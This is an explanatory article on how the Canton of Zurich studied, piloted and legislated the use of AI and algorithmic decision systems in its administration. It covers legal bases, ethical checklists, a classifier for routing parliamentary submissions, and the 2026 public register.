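# The Canton of Zurich's studies and rules on AI in public administration

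## The 2021 study and the legal conditions for using AI

The Canton of Zurich is the most populous of Switzerland's 26 cantons and has its own constitution, parliament and administrative law. Since 2021 it has been working out how its authorities may use artificial intelligence (AI). It first commissioned a study of the legal and ethical questions, then followed it with a pilot project and guidance for staff. In March 2026 it passed a revised data protection act that requires authorities to list algorithmic decision systems in a public register.

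The Cantonal Council (Kantonsrat) is the parliament. The Government Council (Regierungsrat) is the executive, and each of its members heads a directorate, the cantonal equivalent of a ministry. The Government Council's staff office, the State Chancellery (Staatskanzlei), leads the work on digital administration. The Information and Data Protection Act (IDG) of 2007 governs access to official information and the handling of personal data. It applies to every "public body", including the municipalities, and a data protection commissioner supervises compliance.

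### How the study came about

In April 2018 the Government Council adopted a Digital Administration Strategy for the years 2018 to 2023. Kanton Zürich's *Strategie Digitale Verwaltung* defines digital change as modernising the administration so that it supports people in exercising their rights and duties and creates public value. The canton pursued the strategy mainly through an "impulse programme" of projects, most of which involved several directorates. The AI study was a preliminary project in this programme, numbered IP6.4. The Government Council's *Strategie Digitale Verwaltung, Impulsprogramm* (2020), a progress review of 28 projects, lists IP6.4 among five that had not yet begun and whose deadlines were in serious doubt. A similar project in the programme, on blockchain, produced a study and a guide to help officials judge whether the technology suited their problem, according to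 the Government Council (2022).

The State Chancellery gave the AI commission to Nadja Braun Binder, professor of public law at the University of Basel, who worked with AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a non-profit that examines automated decision-making. According to the University of Basel's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Public Administration*, she was to find out which conditions favour the use of AI in the cantonal administration, what the obstacles are and how the canton could remove them. She and her team were also to assess how useful existing ethical guidelines are to officials, draw up a checklist for deciding when a planned use needs a new legal basis, and recommend how to use AI lawfully.

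The resulting report, Braun Binder, Spielkamp and colleagues' *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (2021), has ten authors and runs to 100 pages. The final version is dated 28 February 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2021) announced that the canton, the university and AlgorithmWatch would present the report publicly at an online event on 20 April. The report combines a legal analysis with an ethical one, which includes the checklists that the canton later tried out. It covers actual and potential uses of AI in tax and social insurance procedures, police work (predictive policing, video analysis, number-plate recognition) and the execution of criminal sentences, as well as chatbots.

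### Simple and complex systems

Two months after the presentation, three members of the Cantonal Council, Nicola Yuste, Gabriel Mäder and Wilma Willi, asked the government which such systems it was using and on what legal authority. The Government Council's reply, *Anfrage (Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung des Kantons Zürich)* (2021), defines an algorithmic decision system (AES, from the German) as software containing rules from which a decision can follow. The canton's basic distinction between these systems is where their rules come from.

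In a simple system, people write the rules. The government gives the example of a speeding fine. The software looks up the measured excess speed in a fixed catalogue of fines and sets the amount automatically. Anyone can read the catalogue, and it leaves no room for discretion, so a clerk would always arrive at the same amount as the software.

In a complex system, an algorithm is trained towards a desired result and derives the rules from data. Software then applies those rules to new cases. The Government Council gave the example of machine translation, which succeeded through training on many examples after linguists had worked for years without producing good rules. It listed estimating the risk that people in the prison system pose, including the risk of reoffending, as a possible future use. There is no catalogue for estimating that risk, so a model would look for patterns in past cases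 and return a probability. Prisoners who doubted the result would have no table to check it against.

In September 2021 the canton had few systems of either kind. The cantonal unemployment fund had run a simple system, a "payout robot", since 2020. The Statistical Office used a complex one to estimate the expected share of yes votes in each municipality, so that staff could spot implausible results on voting days, and the migration office used another to plan staffing. By the government's count, most of the administration's automation fell into neither category. It included scripts that copied data from one program to another.

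### Is there a legal basis, and is it detailed enough?

Citing the study in a lecture at the University of Zurich, the State Chancellery (2024) divided the legal questions into two groups. Legality, public interest and proportionality determine whether an authority may use AI at all. Other principles of administrative law, such as equality before the law, the ban on arbitrariness and good faith, govern how it must design the application.

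Legality comes first because the federal and cantonal constitutions both make law the basis of everything the state does. In *Die digitale Verwaltung*, a class for members of the Cantonal Council, Bernstein and Braun Binder (2025) set out two criteria for an adequate legal basis. These are its level, or rank (an act of parliament stands above a government ordinance), and its density, or how precisely it describes what the authority may do. The more a measure restricts people's rights, the higher-ranking and more precise its legal basis must be. Any limit on a fundamental right requires a legal basis, and Article 36 of the Federal Constitution requires that basis to be in an act if the limit is serious.

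This is easy for the speeding fine, because the offence and the amounts are already law and the software only looks them up. It is harder for an estimate of reoffending, which could affect whether someone gets leave or release. Such an estimate would also draw on criminal records, which count as "special" personal data under the IDG. § 8 of that act permits processing such data only on the basis of a sufficiently precise provision in a formal act. An official planning such a model would have to find such a provision or ask the Cantonal Council for one.

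When asked which laws authorise complex systems, the Government Council named the constitution's general principles of administrative action, the act on the organisation of the government, the Administrative Procedure Act (VRG), the IDG and special acts such as the Statistics Act. Most of these provisions are very general. They can be a sufficient legal basis for a low-stakes tool, as the canton's own pilot shows. *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (Ruiz Palmero, Stadler and colleagues, 2023) describes the pilot, in which software suggests the directorate that should deal with a parliamentary request. A State Chancellery lawyer checked the plan before work began and found the general principles and the Statistics Act sufficient. She also established that the software would process no special personal data and would endanger no fundamental rights. The general provisions sufficed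 largely because of this second finding, which nobody could make about software that scores a prisoner's risk.

In 2021 the Government Council considered general rules on AI premature, because the technology was young and suitable uses had yet to emerge. It preferred to look for legal gaps case by case. HERMES, the project management method the administration uses, calls for legal clarification at a very early stage, and a project has to stop if nobody can close a gap. This position is defensible as long as someone on each project can recognise a gap, which is presumably why the study's brief included a checklist for that purpose.

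Other legislators have acted sooner. In her 2025 class, Braun Binder cited a new section of a cantonal tax act on tax assessment using algorithmic systems, in force since 1 January of that year. A month later, Mäder, Yuste and Urs Wegmann cited the Canton of Solothurn in the question that opens the Government Council's *Anfrage (Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz im Steuerwesen)* (2025). Solothurn had recently created a legal basis of this kind in its tax law. Kanton Zürich had already taken a similar view in a paper on digital basic services, where it conceded that tools with such broad uses usually cannot rest on existing specialist acts and need their own legal basis. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a general-purpose AI model.

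Bernstein and Braun Binder proposed looking for legal gaps across the whole administration in two stages. The canton would first identify specific uses of AI through workshops, surveys of need and comparison with other administrations. Lawyers would then check the existing provisions against those uses, using comparative law, expert interviews and scenarios. The uses come first because nobody can judge whether a provision is precise enough without knowing what the software will do.

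### Public interest, proportionality and equal treatment

An authority with a legal basis must still act in the public interest and proportionately. Swiss lawyers divide proportionality into three requirements: the measure must be suitable for its purpose, no milder measure may work as well, and the burden on the person must be reasonable. A model that predicts badly is unsuitable, however cheap it is. Saving effort is a legitimate interest, and it carries the most weight where there are many easy cases. The Government Council saw potential for simple systems in permits that authorities issue in very large numbers, on clearly defined conditions and with little or no need for examination.

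For complex systems that decide about people, the government called special monitoring of decision quality, together with adequate embedding in social processes, "absolutely necessary", because humans may be unable to follow how these systems reach a decision. It did not say who should do the monitoring.

Software can help ensure equal treatment because a fixed rule treats like cases alike every time, but rules learned from data can discriminate. In a talk to the Zurich data protection conference, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Verwaltung*, Braun Binder (2022) traced the legal difficulties of AI to the data, the algorithms and the degree of automation, and she placed the ban on discrimination under both data and algorithms. A model can learn to disadvantage a group from poor data, or from accurate data about a world in which that group already fares worse. Data protection law requires data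 to be accurate, which helps against poor data. Braun Binder therefore listed as a gap the lack of rules against discrimination that does not stem from incorrect, incomplete or unsuitable data.

Her 2025 slides include the case of the AMS, Austria's public employment service, which developed a model to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The model gave women a lower score than otherwise identical men. The prediction may be accurate if the labour market also disadvantages women, but an authority that uses it to allocate help may still be discriminating.

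### The right to be heard and to be given reasons

Under § 10 of the VRG, an authority must give reasons for its written orders. Someone who does not know why the authority refused a permit cannot judge whether to appeal, and a court has little to review. For Bernstein and Braun Binder, the central question for administrative procedures was how an authority can keep an AI-supported decision comprehensible when the model is a "black box".

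Publishing the model does not solve this. In the technical half of the class, Abraham Bernstein, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, showed a small neural network that predicts whether a person aboard the Titanic survived, based on class, age group and sex. The data cover 2,201 people, and the slide shows all 68 of the network's numbers. One node adds 2.109 for a child and subtracts 2.100 for an adult. Although the whole model is visible, nobody could use those numbers to explain one passenger's result in terms a court would accept. Models in real use can have millions or billions of such numbers.

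Bernstein also showed decision trees, which an algorithm learns from data too, but which a person can read as a chain of questions. The canton's two categories sort systems by who made the rules, so they are at best a rough guide to whether an official can follow those rules, as the duty to give reasons requires. A short learned tree might be easier to follow than a hand-written rulebook with thousands of exceptions.

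The right to be heard raises a related problem. Before an authority decides against someone, it must let that person put their side and take it into account. A fully automated procedure has no official to do this unless the designers build in a stage for it. For the speeding fine, a fairly simple remedy is to let the driver object and have a person review the objection. The problem is harder where the law gives the authority discretion. The authority must use that discretion by considering what is particular about the case, but a model trained on past cases reproduces what was usual in them. Braun Binder raised the question of a right to a human decision in this connection, without presenting it as settled law.

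The Government Council's list of future uses for AI includes harmless ones, such as describing images for blind users. The Council also named examining claims and recruiting staff as areas where complex systems might decide automatically. Both involve judgement about individuals, and past recruitment data can easily reflect past preferences.

Lawmakers have tended to distinguish fully automated decisions from decision support, which looks safer because an official still signs. The new federal data protection act, which binds federal authorities and private companies, requires them to inform people about fully automated individual decisions. Braun Binder argued for extending such duties to partial automation. Her later slides list a challenge that helps to explain why: officials lack the digital literacy they need to check a system's recommendations. An official who cannot tell a good risk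 score from a bad one will tend to follow it, so the signature does little to protect the person affected.

The study predates ChatGPT, and her 2025 class covers the newer risk of fluent but false output in more detail. The slides cite the case of New York lawyers whom a judge fined after ChatGPT gave them invented court cases. Reasons drafted by a chatbot may read well but have no connection with how anyone reached the decision. ITSL's *Transparenz durch Begründung von Verfügungen* (2024), published by June of that year, is devoted to the duty to give reasons. It is part of a series by researchers in Zurich and Basel, including Braun Binder, on the main challenges of AI in companies and administration.

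### The data protection duties

If a system handles personal data, the 2007 IDG adds further duties. A public body may process such data only as far as this is suitable and necessary for its legal tasks (§ 8), and in principle only for the purpose for which it collected them (§ 9). The second rule limits the use of old case files as training data, because they were not collected to train models. To use them this way, the body needs a legal provision that allows the new use, the consent of the people concerned, or data that no longer identify anyone.

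Under § 10, the public body must then assess how the planned processing would affect the people concerned. If this data protection impact assessment reveals special risks to their fundamental rights, the body must submit the project to the canton's data protection commissioner (Datenschutzbeauftragte) for a prior check. The commissioner's leaflet for AI projects, *Vorgehen beim Einsatz von KI bei öffentlichen Organen*, lists the assessment among the documents to submit. A model that predicts reoffending would almost certainly need a prior check, though a tool for sorting parliamentary requests would probably not.

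These duties matter because they apply before a system goes live and involve someone from outside the project, but they address only some of the legal questions. Braun Binder concluded in 2022 that AI raises many questions well beyond data protection, above all about discrimination, the comprehensibility of individual decisions and the guarantees of fair procedure. Even within data protection, she saw a conflict that the existing rules do not resolve between the need for enough suitable data to train a reliable model and the principle of data minimisation.

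### What the study recommended

In their question of June 2021, Yuste, Mäder and Willi singled out three recommendations from the study and asked what the government meant to do about them:

- enter all algorithmic decision systems in a public register;
- use checklists to assess the consequences of a system;
- sort systems by an ethical triage, so that unproblematic ones pass quickly and potentially riskier ones get a closer look.

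The 2021 study includes a checklist for the necessary legal basis, which AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems in the Public Sector* lists as part of the commission. The Government Council described the study's ideas as proposals that should accompany every project with a complex system and could form the basis for later steps. In 2025, Braun Binder urged the Cantonal Council to make clear rules to provide legal certainty, involve both lawyers and technical experts in drafting them, and keep training the staff who work with the systems.

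## The ethical checklists and the pilot that tried them

A system can meet every legal condition and still be unfair or useless. The 2021 study therefore includes an ethical impact assessment that officials can apply to each algorithmic decision system they plan. It has two checklists. The first is a short screening, and the second, used if the screening shows it is needed, guides officials in writing a detailed "transparency report". In June 2021 AlgorithmWatch published the method in English as a separate tool, *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* by Loi, Mätzener and colleagues.

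### Four goals and three means

The method rests on seven principles, which Loi and colleagues chose after reviewing existing ethics guidelines. Four are goals in themselves. Avoiding harm covers violations of privacy and other rights as well as physical harm. Fairness means treating people alike when they are alike in relevant respects, so exam grades should depend on performance and not on height. Autonomy means that people can make their own choices and contest decisions about them, and that officials do not end up just following a machine's instructions. The fourth goal, beneficence, or doing good, comes from medical ethics. Loi and colleagues added it because a framework concerned only with harm would discourage almost any innovation.

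The other three principles (control, transparency and accountability) are means to these goals. Control includes testing, monitoring and the ability to intervene. Transparency means giving information to people outside the institution, and accountability means that someone identifiable has to answer for the results.

The method screens systems with yes-or-no questions about what they do, instead of scoring their risk. Canada and New Zealand have tools for grading a system's impact in words such as "moderate" and "high". Loi and colleagues objected that such words are vague, and that officials who face extra paperwork for a high rating have a reason to choose a lower one. They also criticised World Economic Forum guidance that takes into account how many people a system affects, because a system that badly harms a few people could then pass as low-risk. Yes-or-no questions reduce the incentive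 to understate risk but do not remove it, since a "yes" can still mean that a project needs a report, and Loi and colleagues left open who should answer the questions.

### From screening to transparency report

Officials answer the 19 screening questions at the start of a project. Some concern data and security, such as "May malicious parties have especially strong motives to hack the system?" (1.2). Others concern the people affected, including whether the system influences decisions about individuals (1.3), whether they can avoid it (1.6) and whether the harm of a wrong decision is fully reversible (1.8). The rest cover effects on public life, how the model works, whether staff are competent to overrule it (1.18) and dependence on other people's infrastructure (1.19).

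A flow chart connects the answers to the questions of the transparency report, numbered 2.1 to 2.20. Usually a "yes" means that officials must write a report, and it also selects the questions they must answer. For question 1.7 it is a "no" that has this effect. Four examples show how the selection works:

| Screening question | Trigger | What the report must then cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Does the decision involve special categories of personal data? | Yes | Privacy goals (2.2.1), people affected (2.8.1), privacy methods (2.10), remaining risks (2.18) |
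| 1.7 Can the person prove a decision wrong without going to court? | No | Who handles feedback and challenges (2.5, 2.6), monitoring (2.14), ways to contest (2.15), comparison with the previous system (2.17), challenges so far (2.20) |
| 1.14 Does the system rely on a statistical model of human behaviour or personal traits? | Yes | Fairness goals (2.2.3), people affected (2.8.1), measurement of bias (2.12), explanations (2.13), unresolved bias (2.19), challenges so far (2.20) |
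| 1.19 Does the system rely on third-party infrastructure outside the public body's full control? | Yes | Effects on staff (2.8.2) |

Every report must also answer eleven common questions, beginning with "What is the problem the system is designed to solve?" (2.1). A single "yes" at 1.19 therefore leads to a report with twelve answers. Officials write the report in stages. They cover purpose and responsibilities before they design the system, methods and performance after testing, and challenges to the system's decisions once it is running.

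If nothing has triggered a report, officials must still say whether they believe the project raises ethical issues. If they answer "no", the chart ends with "This seems a low-risk project" and a recommendation to keep a record of the answers.

The screening has no question about beneficence. Loi and colleagues covered beneficence in the transparency report, through the questions on purpose and performance (2.1, 2.16 and 2.17), so a project that passes the screening never has to show any benefit.

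### An invented parole system

To illustrate a full report, Loi and colleagues invented a fictional system, "Swiss COMPAS", modelled on the American COMPAS. It scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and judges use the score when deciding on parole.

This system triggers a report for many reasons. It uses confidential data, such as whether a prisoner's friends and relatives have criminal records, and it affects whether someone leaves prison. A prisoner who is refused parole also cannot prove the prediction wrong, because they have no chance to live outside without reoffending.

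The invented canton's answers describe a flawed system. Nobody is responsible for dealing with prisoners' doubts (2.6), and nobody monitors the system after testing (2.14). Judges know which features count towards the score, but the features' weights are a trade secret (2.13). Loi and colleagues expected most real cases to be flawed, and regarded an honest account of a flawed system as transparent. They did not intend the example as a model of good practice. The report therefore discloses problems without deciding whether a project may go ahead. If it reveals serious inadequacies, officials should rethink the project's goal or spend more on a solution, but the method never requires anyone to stop the project.

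The answers on fairness disclose a trade-off. The canton wants a score to be equally strong evidence of reoffending for men and for women. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, other error rates must then differ between them. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that half of the prisoners rated high-risk and a tenth of those rated low-risk would reoffend, whatever their sex. If the system rates 500 of 1,000 men as high-risk, it wrongly flags 250 of the 700 men who would not reoffend (36%). If it rates 100 of 1,000 women as high-risk, it wrongly flags 50 of the 860 women who would not reoffend (6%). But it misses 90 of the 140 women who would reoffend (64%), compared with 50 of 300 men (17%). Question 2.19 requires officials to describe such a trade-off and explain why they cannot resolve it.

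### The canton's pilot

The canton tried the checklists on a much lower-risk use of AI. After the study appeared, the State Chancellery and the Statistical Office looked for a use that would be helpful in practice and raise no critical data protection issues. They chose sorting parliamentary submissions, which members of the Cantonal Council use to demand information, reports or legislation. The State Chancellery handles 10 to 15 a week. A staff assistant proposes which directorate should take charge, based on the official list of each directorate's responsibilities, similar past cases and experience. The head of the State Chancellery then decides.

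In their May 2023 report, Ruiz Palmero and colleagues concluded from the screening that the project was low-risk and needed no transparency report. The submissions did not concern individual people, and the software would not influence any political decision. The worst likely outcome was a submission going to the wrong directorate, which staff could correct at any time with a tolerable delay.

The team's answer to question 1.14 is debatable. It stated that the software did not rest on a statistical model of human behaviour but provided a set of rules based on logical values. This is an odd description of a neural network trained on thousands of decisions by officials. Taking the question literally, the team could just as well have answered "yes", and would then have had to write a report. Loi and colleagues were probably thinking of models of the people affected, in which case the team's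 answer was right. Still, the question was open to interpretation even in an easy case.

In September 2021 the team interviewed five prospective users in the State Chancellery and the Directorate of Justice and Home Affairs. They wanted software that they could correct and that would learn from the corrections. They also wanted to be able to follow its suggestions and tell it when responsibilities changed.

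The team then built two methods, which resemble two of the assistants' own: looking at past cases and consulting the list of responsibilities.

The method based on past cases is a classifier trained on submissions from the parliament's public database, which goes back to 1987. The team dropped documents from which software could not extract the text, leaving 8,470. It started from DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019 that turns a text into a series of numbers, and trained it to predict from those numbers which directorate had dealt with the submission. The team used 80% of the data for training and kept 20% for testing. It also repeated examples from the smaller directorates ("upsampling") so that the larger ones would not dominate the training.

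The other method needs no past cases, which is why researchers call it "zero-shot". A German language model estimates how close the submission is in meaning to each of the 129 responsibilities listed in a government ordinance. It has no other information about the administration. For example, the ordinance assigns statistics in general to the Directorate of Justice and Home Affairs but education statistics to the Education Directorate. A model that only compares meanings can easily miss such a distinction.

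### How good were the results?

The classifier chose between directorates with a test accuracy of 92.5%. The team estimated that zero-shot matching was 73% accurate. It took an average of 241 seconds per submission because the model had to run 129 times on a server without a graphics processor. Merging the responsibilities into 35 groups cut the time to 74 seconds, and merging them into one block per directorate cut it to 18 seconds, but the estimated accuracy fell to 28% in both cases.

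Even the 73% overstates the accuracy, because the team counted a result as correct if any responsibility that scored above 70% belonged to the right directorate. *Reality Check*, an undated presentation by Mazenauer, the Statistical Office's head of data, gives the scores for a question about wearing masks. Health and epidemics scored 86%, external relations 83% and protection against natural hazards 81%. These belong to three different directorates, so the result would have counted as correct whichever of the three was responsible. Ruiz Palmero and colleagues acknowledged that the true accuracy must be lower.

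The team also tried to sort submissions within directorates, where it had far less data. In the Directorate of Justice and Home Affairs, it had about 340 items to sort into "society", "law" and "other". Accuracy was 73%, and the team called the results unusable.

The published numbers suggest that the 92.5% is not, as it seems, the share of submissions for which the classifier found the right directorate. Ruiz Palmero and colleagues give an accuracy for each directorate without defining it. For the State Chancellery it is 98.4%, but only about 29 of its 147 submissions can have been in the test data. Classifying 28 of 29 correctly would give 96.6%, and classifying all 29 correctly would give 100%.

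The results of the task with 340 items suggest that the team treated each group as a separate yes-or-no question (does this item belong here?) and counted every correct "no" as a success. A fifth of 340 is 68, and the accuracies for the three groups are exactly 50, 41 and 58 out of 68, even though the "other" group had only 36 items in total. The three accuracies average 73%, which is the published overall result. The average for the eight directorates is likewise 92.5%.

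If this is right, a program that always answered "no" would also score well. The last column of the following table is calculated on that assumption and does not come from the pilot report.

| Directorate or office | Submissions | Classifier | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,802 | 88.3% | 78.7% |
| Economic Affairs | 1,587 | 89.2% | 81.3% |
| Education | 1,303 | 92.9% | 84.6% |
| Justice and Home Affairs | 1,007 | 92.3% | 88.1% |
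| Finance | 984 | 92.2% | 88.4% |
| Security | 820 | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Health | 820 | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| State Chancellery | 147 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 92.5% | 87.5% |

On this reading, the classifier was only five percentage points better than a program that never reads the submission. For the State Chancellery there was practically no difference. In the task with 340 items, always answering "no" would score about 68.5% on average, and the model scored 73%.

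This comparison probably makes the classifier look worse than it was. If it had named exactly one directorate each time, every mistake would have produced two wrong answers, a "yes" for the wrong directorate and a "no" for the right one. An error rate of 7.5% over eight questions comes to 0.6 wrong answers per submission, so about three submissions in ten would go to the wrong place. The resulting accuracy of about 70% would be much better than the 21% from always suggesting the Building Directorate. The classifier could be useful to an assistant who checks its suggestions, but it is far from good enough to replace the assistant.

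Ruiz Palmero and colleagues defended some of the classifier's mistakes. They could often see why it disagreed with the actual assignment, for instance when it named an authority that was not in charge but would certainly be involved. They conceded that the classifier had learned some outdated assignments, because responsibilities had moved between directorates since the 1990s. They found no automatic way to correct these, although the interviewees had asked for one.

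It is also unclear how much the software would have helped. According to Mazenauer, most submissions are easy to assign and staff mainly need support with the complex ones, about which little can be learned from an overall average. One aim of the pilot was to demonstrate the added value over manual work, but the team published no figures on how long assistants take by hand or how often they are wrong. Question 2.17 of the transparency report requires a comparison with the previous system, but the team did not have to answer it because the pilot had passed the screening.

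The technical results are now mainly of historical interest. Both language models are of a kind that predates ChatGPT, and the team said in 2023 that German models were still less precise than English ones. A current general-purpose model can read a submission and the full list of responsibilities, then propose a directorate and give reasons, in seconds.

### What the team recommended, and what happened to the prototype

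The pilot was a weak test of the checklists. The team deliberately chose a case without legal or ethical risks, and the screening, as expected, found none. The pilot did not test the transparency report, the more demanding part of the method. The team did find that the checklists had made it more aware of legal and ethical questions early on.

Its recommendations go further than what the checklists required of the pilot. Ruiz Palmero and colleagues wanted authorities to publish a transparency report even for low-risk applications. They also wanted projects to appear in a public register from the pilot phase on, so that researchers and civil society could raise problems early. Authorities might also publish the algorithms where this would not reveal individual data or trade secrets.

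They also called for an advice office for all directorates, where lawyers, data scientists and ethicists would assess projects and check data for various kinds of disadvantage. This could reduce the conflict of interest when a project team screens its own work. The canton has since piloted an advice office, which receives about two enquiries a week, according to the Government Council (2026).

The staff involved liked the project and suggested many further uses, mostly for repetitive tasks. But directorates recorded their business in different ways, which made it hard to link their data, and the canton had no suitable infrastructure for running such software in daily work. The team also recommended common data standards, more training in data and statistics, and open-source systems where possible.

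The prototype ran on an experimental server, where users could drop a file into a browser window. Staff wanted the suggestions to appear in GEVER, the electronic records system they use every day. GEVER is proprietary, so the team could not build this without the manufacturer. Integrating the prototype with GEVER would also have been a reason to repeat the screening, because question 1.19 concerns this kind of dependence.

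In May 2023 the decision was still open, pending a quote from the supplier and a cost-benefit analysis. Mazenauer's slides describe integration as expensive. The prototype appears never to have gone into regular use. The Government Council's *KI in der kantonalen Verwaltung*, a reply of 10 December 2025 to members of the Cantonal Council, lists the few AI tools developed for the canton that were in live use. The list includes handwriting recognition for historical documents and a plausibility check for election results, but no tool for sorting submissions. The members had assumed that staff were already using AI-supported decision aids in pilots with GEVER. The government replied that, as far as it knew, there was no direct integration.

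The ethical impact assessment remained optional during these years. In September 2021, the month of the interviews, the Government Council had no concrete plans to implement the study's recommendations. In March 2025, it told another member in *Risiken der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kanton Zürich* (2025) that the method was available to the administration for AI projects. That December, it was still examining a method for assessing the effects of AI on fundamental rights and ethics, along with a supporting advisory service.

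## The public register and the new duties in law

The ethical checklists stayed optional, but the study's proposal for a public register of algorithmic decision systems became law five years later, when the Cantonal Council included it in the revised IDG of March 2026. The act also gives authorities that use such systems several new duties.

### The inventory of 2021

In a June 2021 question to the government, Yuste, Mäder and Willi complained that nobody could tell which offices used algorithmic decision systems, or for which decisions. The Government Council replied on 22 September with an inventory that was almost a register. It included the payout robot, the plausibility check on voting days, the migration office's staff planning, and AI tools that helped the cantonal police organize large amounts of data. The government added that the tools' results did not lead directly to police measures.

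The government concluded that the administration hardly used complex systems, and only in parts of its statistics and in staff planning. This conclusion overlooked the police tools, which the same reply had listed as complex. The government also left some borderline software out of both categories. The finance administration used machine learning to read invoices, and the Office for Economy and Labour used language software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The government classed both as other forms of automation, although a matching tool influences which jobs a person sees.

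The government planned no concrete steps on the study's recommendations, but it welcomed outside scrutiny. It wanted its open data policy to cover the systems and suitable related data so that researchers could examine them critically.

### Two postulates and a bill

In 2022 members of the Cantonal Council tried again with two postulates. Postulate 9/2022 asked the government to set up the register. In Postulate 323/2022, submitted that September, Mäder asked what legal, ethical and quality requirements should apply to different categories of AI, who should approve systems, and how the canton would check their quality in the long term.

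The revision of the IDG was already under way. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, the public consultation began on 28 June 2022, and the Government Council adopted its bill, number 5923, on 5 July 2023. The bill contained a clause on the register, so the government proposed closing postulate 9/2022.

Mäder did not get an answer until October 2024. In *Qualitätsanforderungen beim Einsatz von KI in der Verwaltung* (2024), the Government Council promised to create the register quickly once there was a legal basis. The State Chancellery had already started a project to build a database that the public could search online. As for who should approve AI systems, the government wrote only that the project would have to examine which offices and committees were suitable. Mäder later told the Cantonal Council that the government had given his questions too little thought.

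The government did not have to wait for the act, since it had published its 2021 inventory without one. But a statute has the practical advantage of binding municipalities and other public bodies, which would have had no duty to contribute to a voluntary list.

### What a public body must list

Under § 14(3) of the revised act, every public body must keep a publicly accessible list of the algorithmic decision systems it uses that may affect people's fundamental rights. The duty depends on use, so a municipality must list such a system whether it bought or built it. The government's 2024 report also covers AI embedded in standard software, so a routine update could add a system that an office has to list.

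The threshold for listing a system is deliberately low. A system qualifies if it could violate fundamental rights, even if it never has. The Government Council interprets those rights broadly, including privacy, protection from discrimination, freedom of expression, political rights and the right to a fair procedure. It gives software for evaluating job applications as an example of a system that belongs on the list. Software that analyses anonymised personal data can also qualify. If in doubt, the public body should list the system.

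Simple systems count as well as complex ones. The government reasons that the IDG is also meant to help people form opinions and keep a check on the state, and that people have an interest in knowing about a system whether it recognises patterns or follows fixed rules. There is also a practical reason, since a benefits system programmed with the wrong income limit will apply it to every applicant, even without machine learning.

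The table below applies the threshold to three systems from the 2021 inventory. The assessments are illustrative and do not come from the canton.

| System | Type | Possible effect on fundamental rights | Entry required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout robot at the unemployment fund | Simple | It handles personal data, and an error could leave someone without income | Yes |
| Plausibility check on voting days | Complex | It could miss a wrong result, which would affect political rights | Yes, at least as a doubtful case |
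| Staff planning at the migration office | Complex | Residents might wait longer; effects on staff depend on whether it evaluates data about individuals | Probably not, unless it does |

The case for an entry in the register is strongest for the simple system and weakest for one of the two complex ones. The voting check also shows why the threshold refers to fundamental rights in general. It uses municipal totals and no information about individual voters, so a register limited to systems that process personal data would leave it out.

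### Information or paperwork?

A low threshold means more entries to write. Members of the Cantonal Council disagreed about this workload when they debated the bill on 15 September 2025, after 23 committee meetings. According to the minutes of the Cantonal Council (2025), Susanne Brunner of the right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted to remove a different list from the bill, one covering the information that authorities hold. She argued that municipalities hold unsurprising data such as names, dates of birth and marital status, and that cataloguing them would cost money without meeting any demand. The council rejected her motion by 119 votes to 43.

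Her objection could also apply to the AES register, although her motion did not concern it. If offices list every doubtful case, a reader may have to search through many harmless tools to find the one that assesses people. Fabian Müller of the Liberals, who also disliked lists for their own sake, defended both this list and the register. He argued that they would give the public some orientation and that the administration itself needed to know what information it had and where.

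The 2021 inventory suggests that the central administration's list would have been short that year. Its future length will probably depend more on what counts as a decision system than on the fundamental rights test. In 2021 the government did not count its data-copying scripts, although they made small decisions, for instance based on whether someone had filled in a field. But if a script rejects an incomplete application for benefits, the applicant may think it should count.

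### Who decides what an entry contains

Yuste proposed a separate section, § 13a, that would have set the register's minimum contents in the act itself, because a register listing only the names of systems would be of little use. Each entry would have included the responsible body, the system's purpose, its data, how it works, who developed it, and the result of the fundamental rights assessment. The register would also have informed people of their rights.

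The Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals and the left-wing Alternative List supported the proposal. It failed in two votes, by 86 to 77 and 85 to 77. Tina Deplazes of the Centre party argued that the technology changes too fast for parliament to keep amending the act, whereas the government can adapt an ordinance quickly. Mäder had argued that people affected by these systems often cannot follow their logic, so the minimum requirements should be in the act, not "hidden" in an ordinance.

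Deplazes's argument is strong for technical details, but the proposal already left those to an ordinance. The items the proposal would have fixed in law, such as a system's purpose and developer, are unlikely to become outdated. As a result of the vote, the government, whose own administration will have to disclose its systems, decides how much an entry must reveal.

The canton sent three draft ordinances to consultation on 15 April 2026. One of them, the Ordinance on the Register of Algorithmic Decision Systems (VAESV), also applies to municipalities. Its two central provisions are § 2, on who is responsible for keeping the register, and § 3, on what it must contain. According to the Government Council's *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz (Totalrevision)* (2026), the register gets its own ordinance partly because transparency is so important in this area. The working group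 that prepared the drafts included the data protection commissioners of the canton and the city of Zurich.

The government's 2024 report indicates what an entry might look like. It described a white paper by Braun Binder and Liliane Obrecht, published that June, as a useful basis for the ordinance. They recommended that an entry include:

- the responsible body, the area of use and its legal basis;
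- the purpose of any processing of personal data, and how the processing works;
- information about the algorithm, including whether people wrote its rules or it derived them from data;
- an assessment of the risks to the population;
- how humans supervise the system;
- when it went into operation and when the body last revised the entry.

This would cover most of what Yuste's proposal would have required and add the legal basis and human supervision, which her minimum list did not mention. However, the government's summary of the white paper does not mention the developer. Without that information, a reader who learns of a fault in one municipality's system would struggle to tell which other municipalities use the same product.

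### The assessment behind the entry

The revised act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment whenever a public body uses algorithmic systems, according to datenrecht.ch. The body must identify and reduce the risks to those rights. It can combine this assessment with the data protection impact assessment, which the act requires only for high-risk processing. Mäder had pushed for that limit in committee so that the data protection assessment would not hold up "every small form".

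The two assessments overlap when a system scores individuals. A data protection assessment of the plausibility check used on voting days would have almost nothing to examine, but a fundamental rights assessment would have to cover what happens if the software misses an error. The new duty therefore addresses part of the gap outside data protection that Braun Binder pointed out in 2022.

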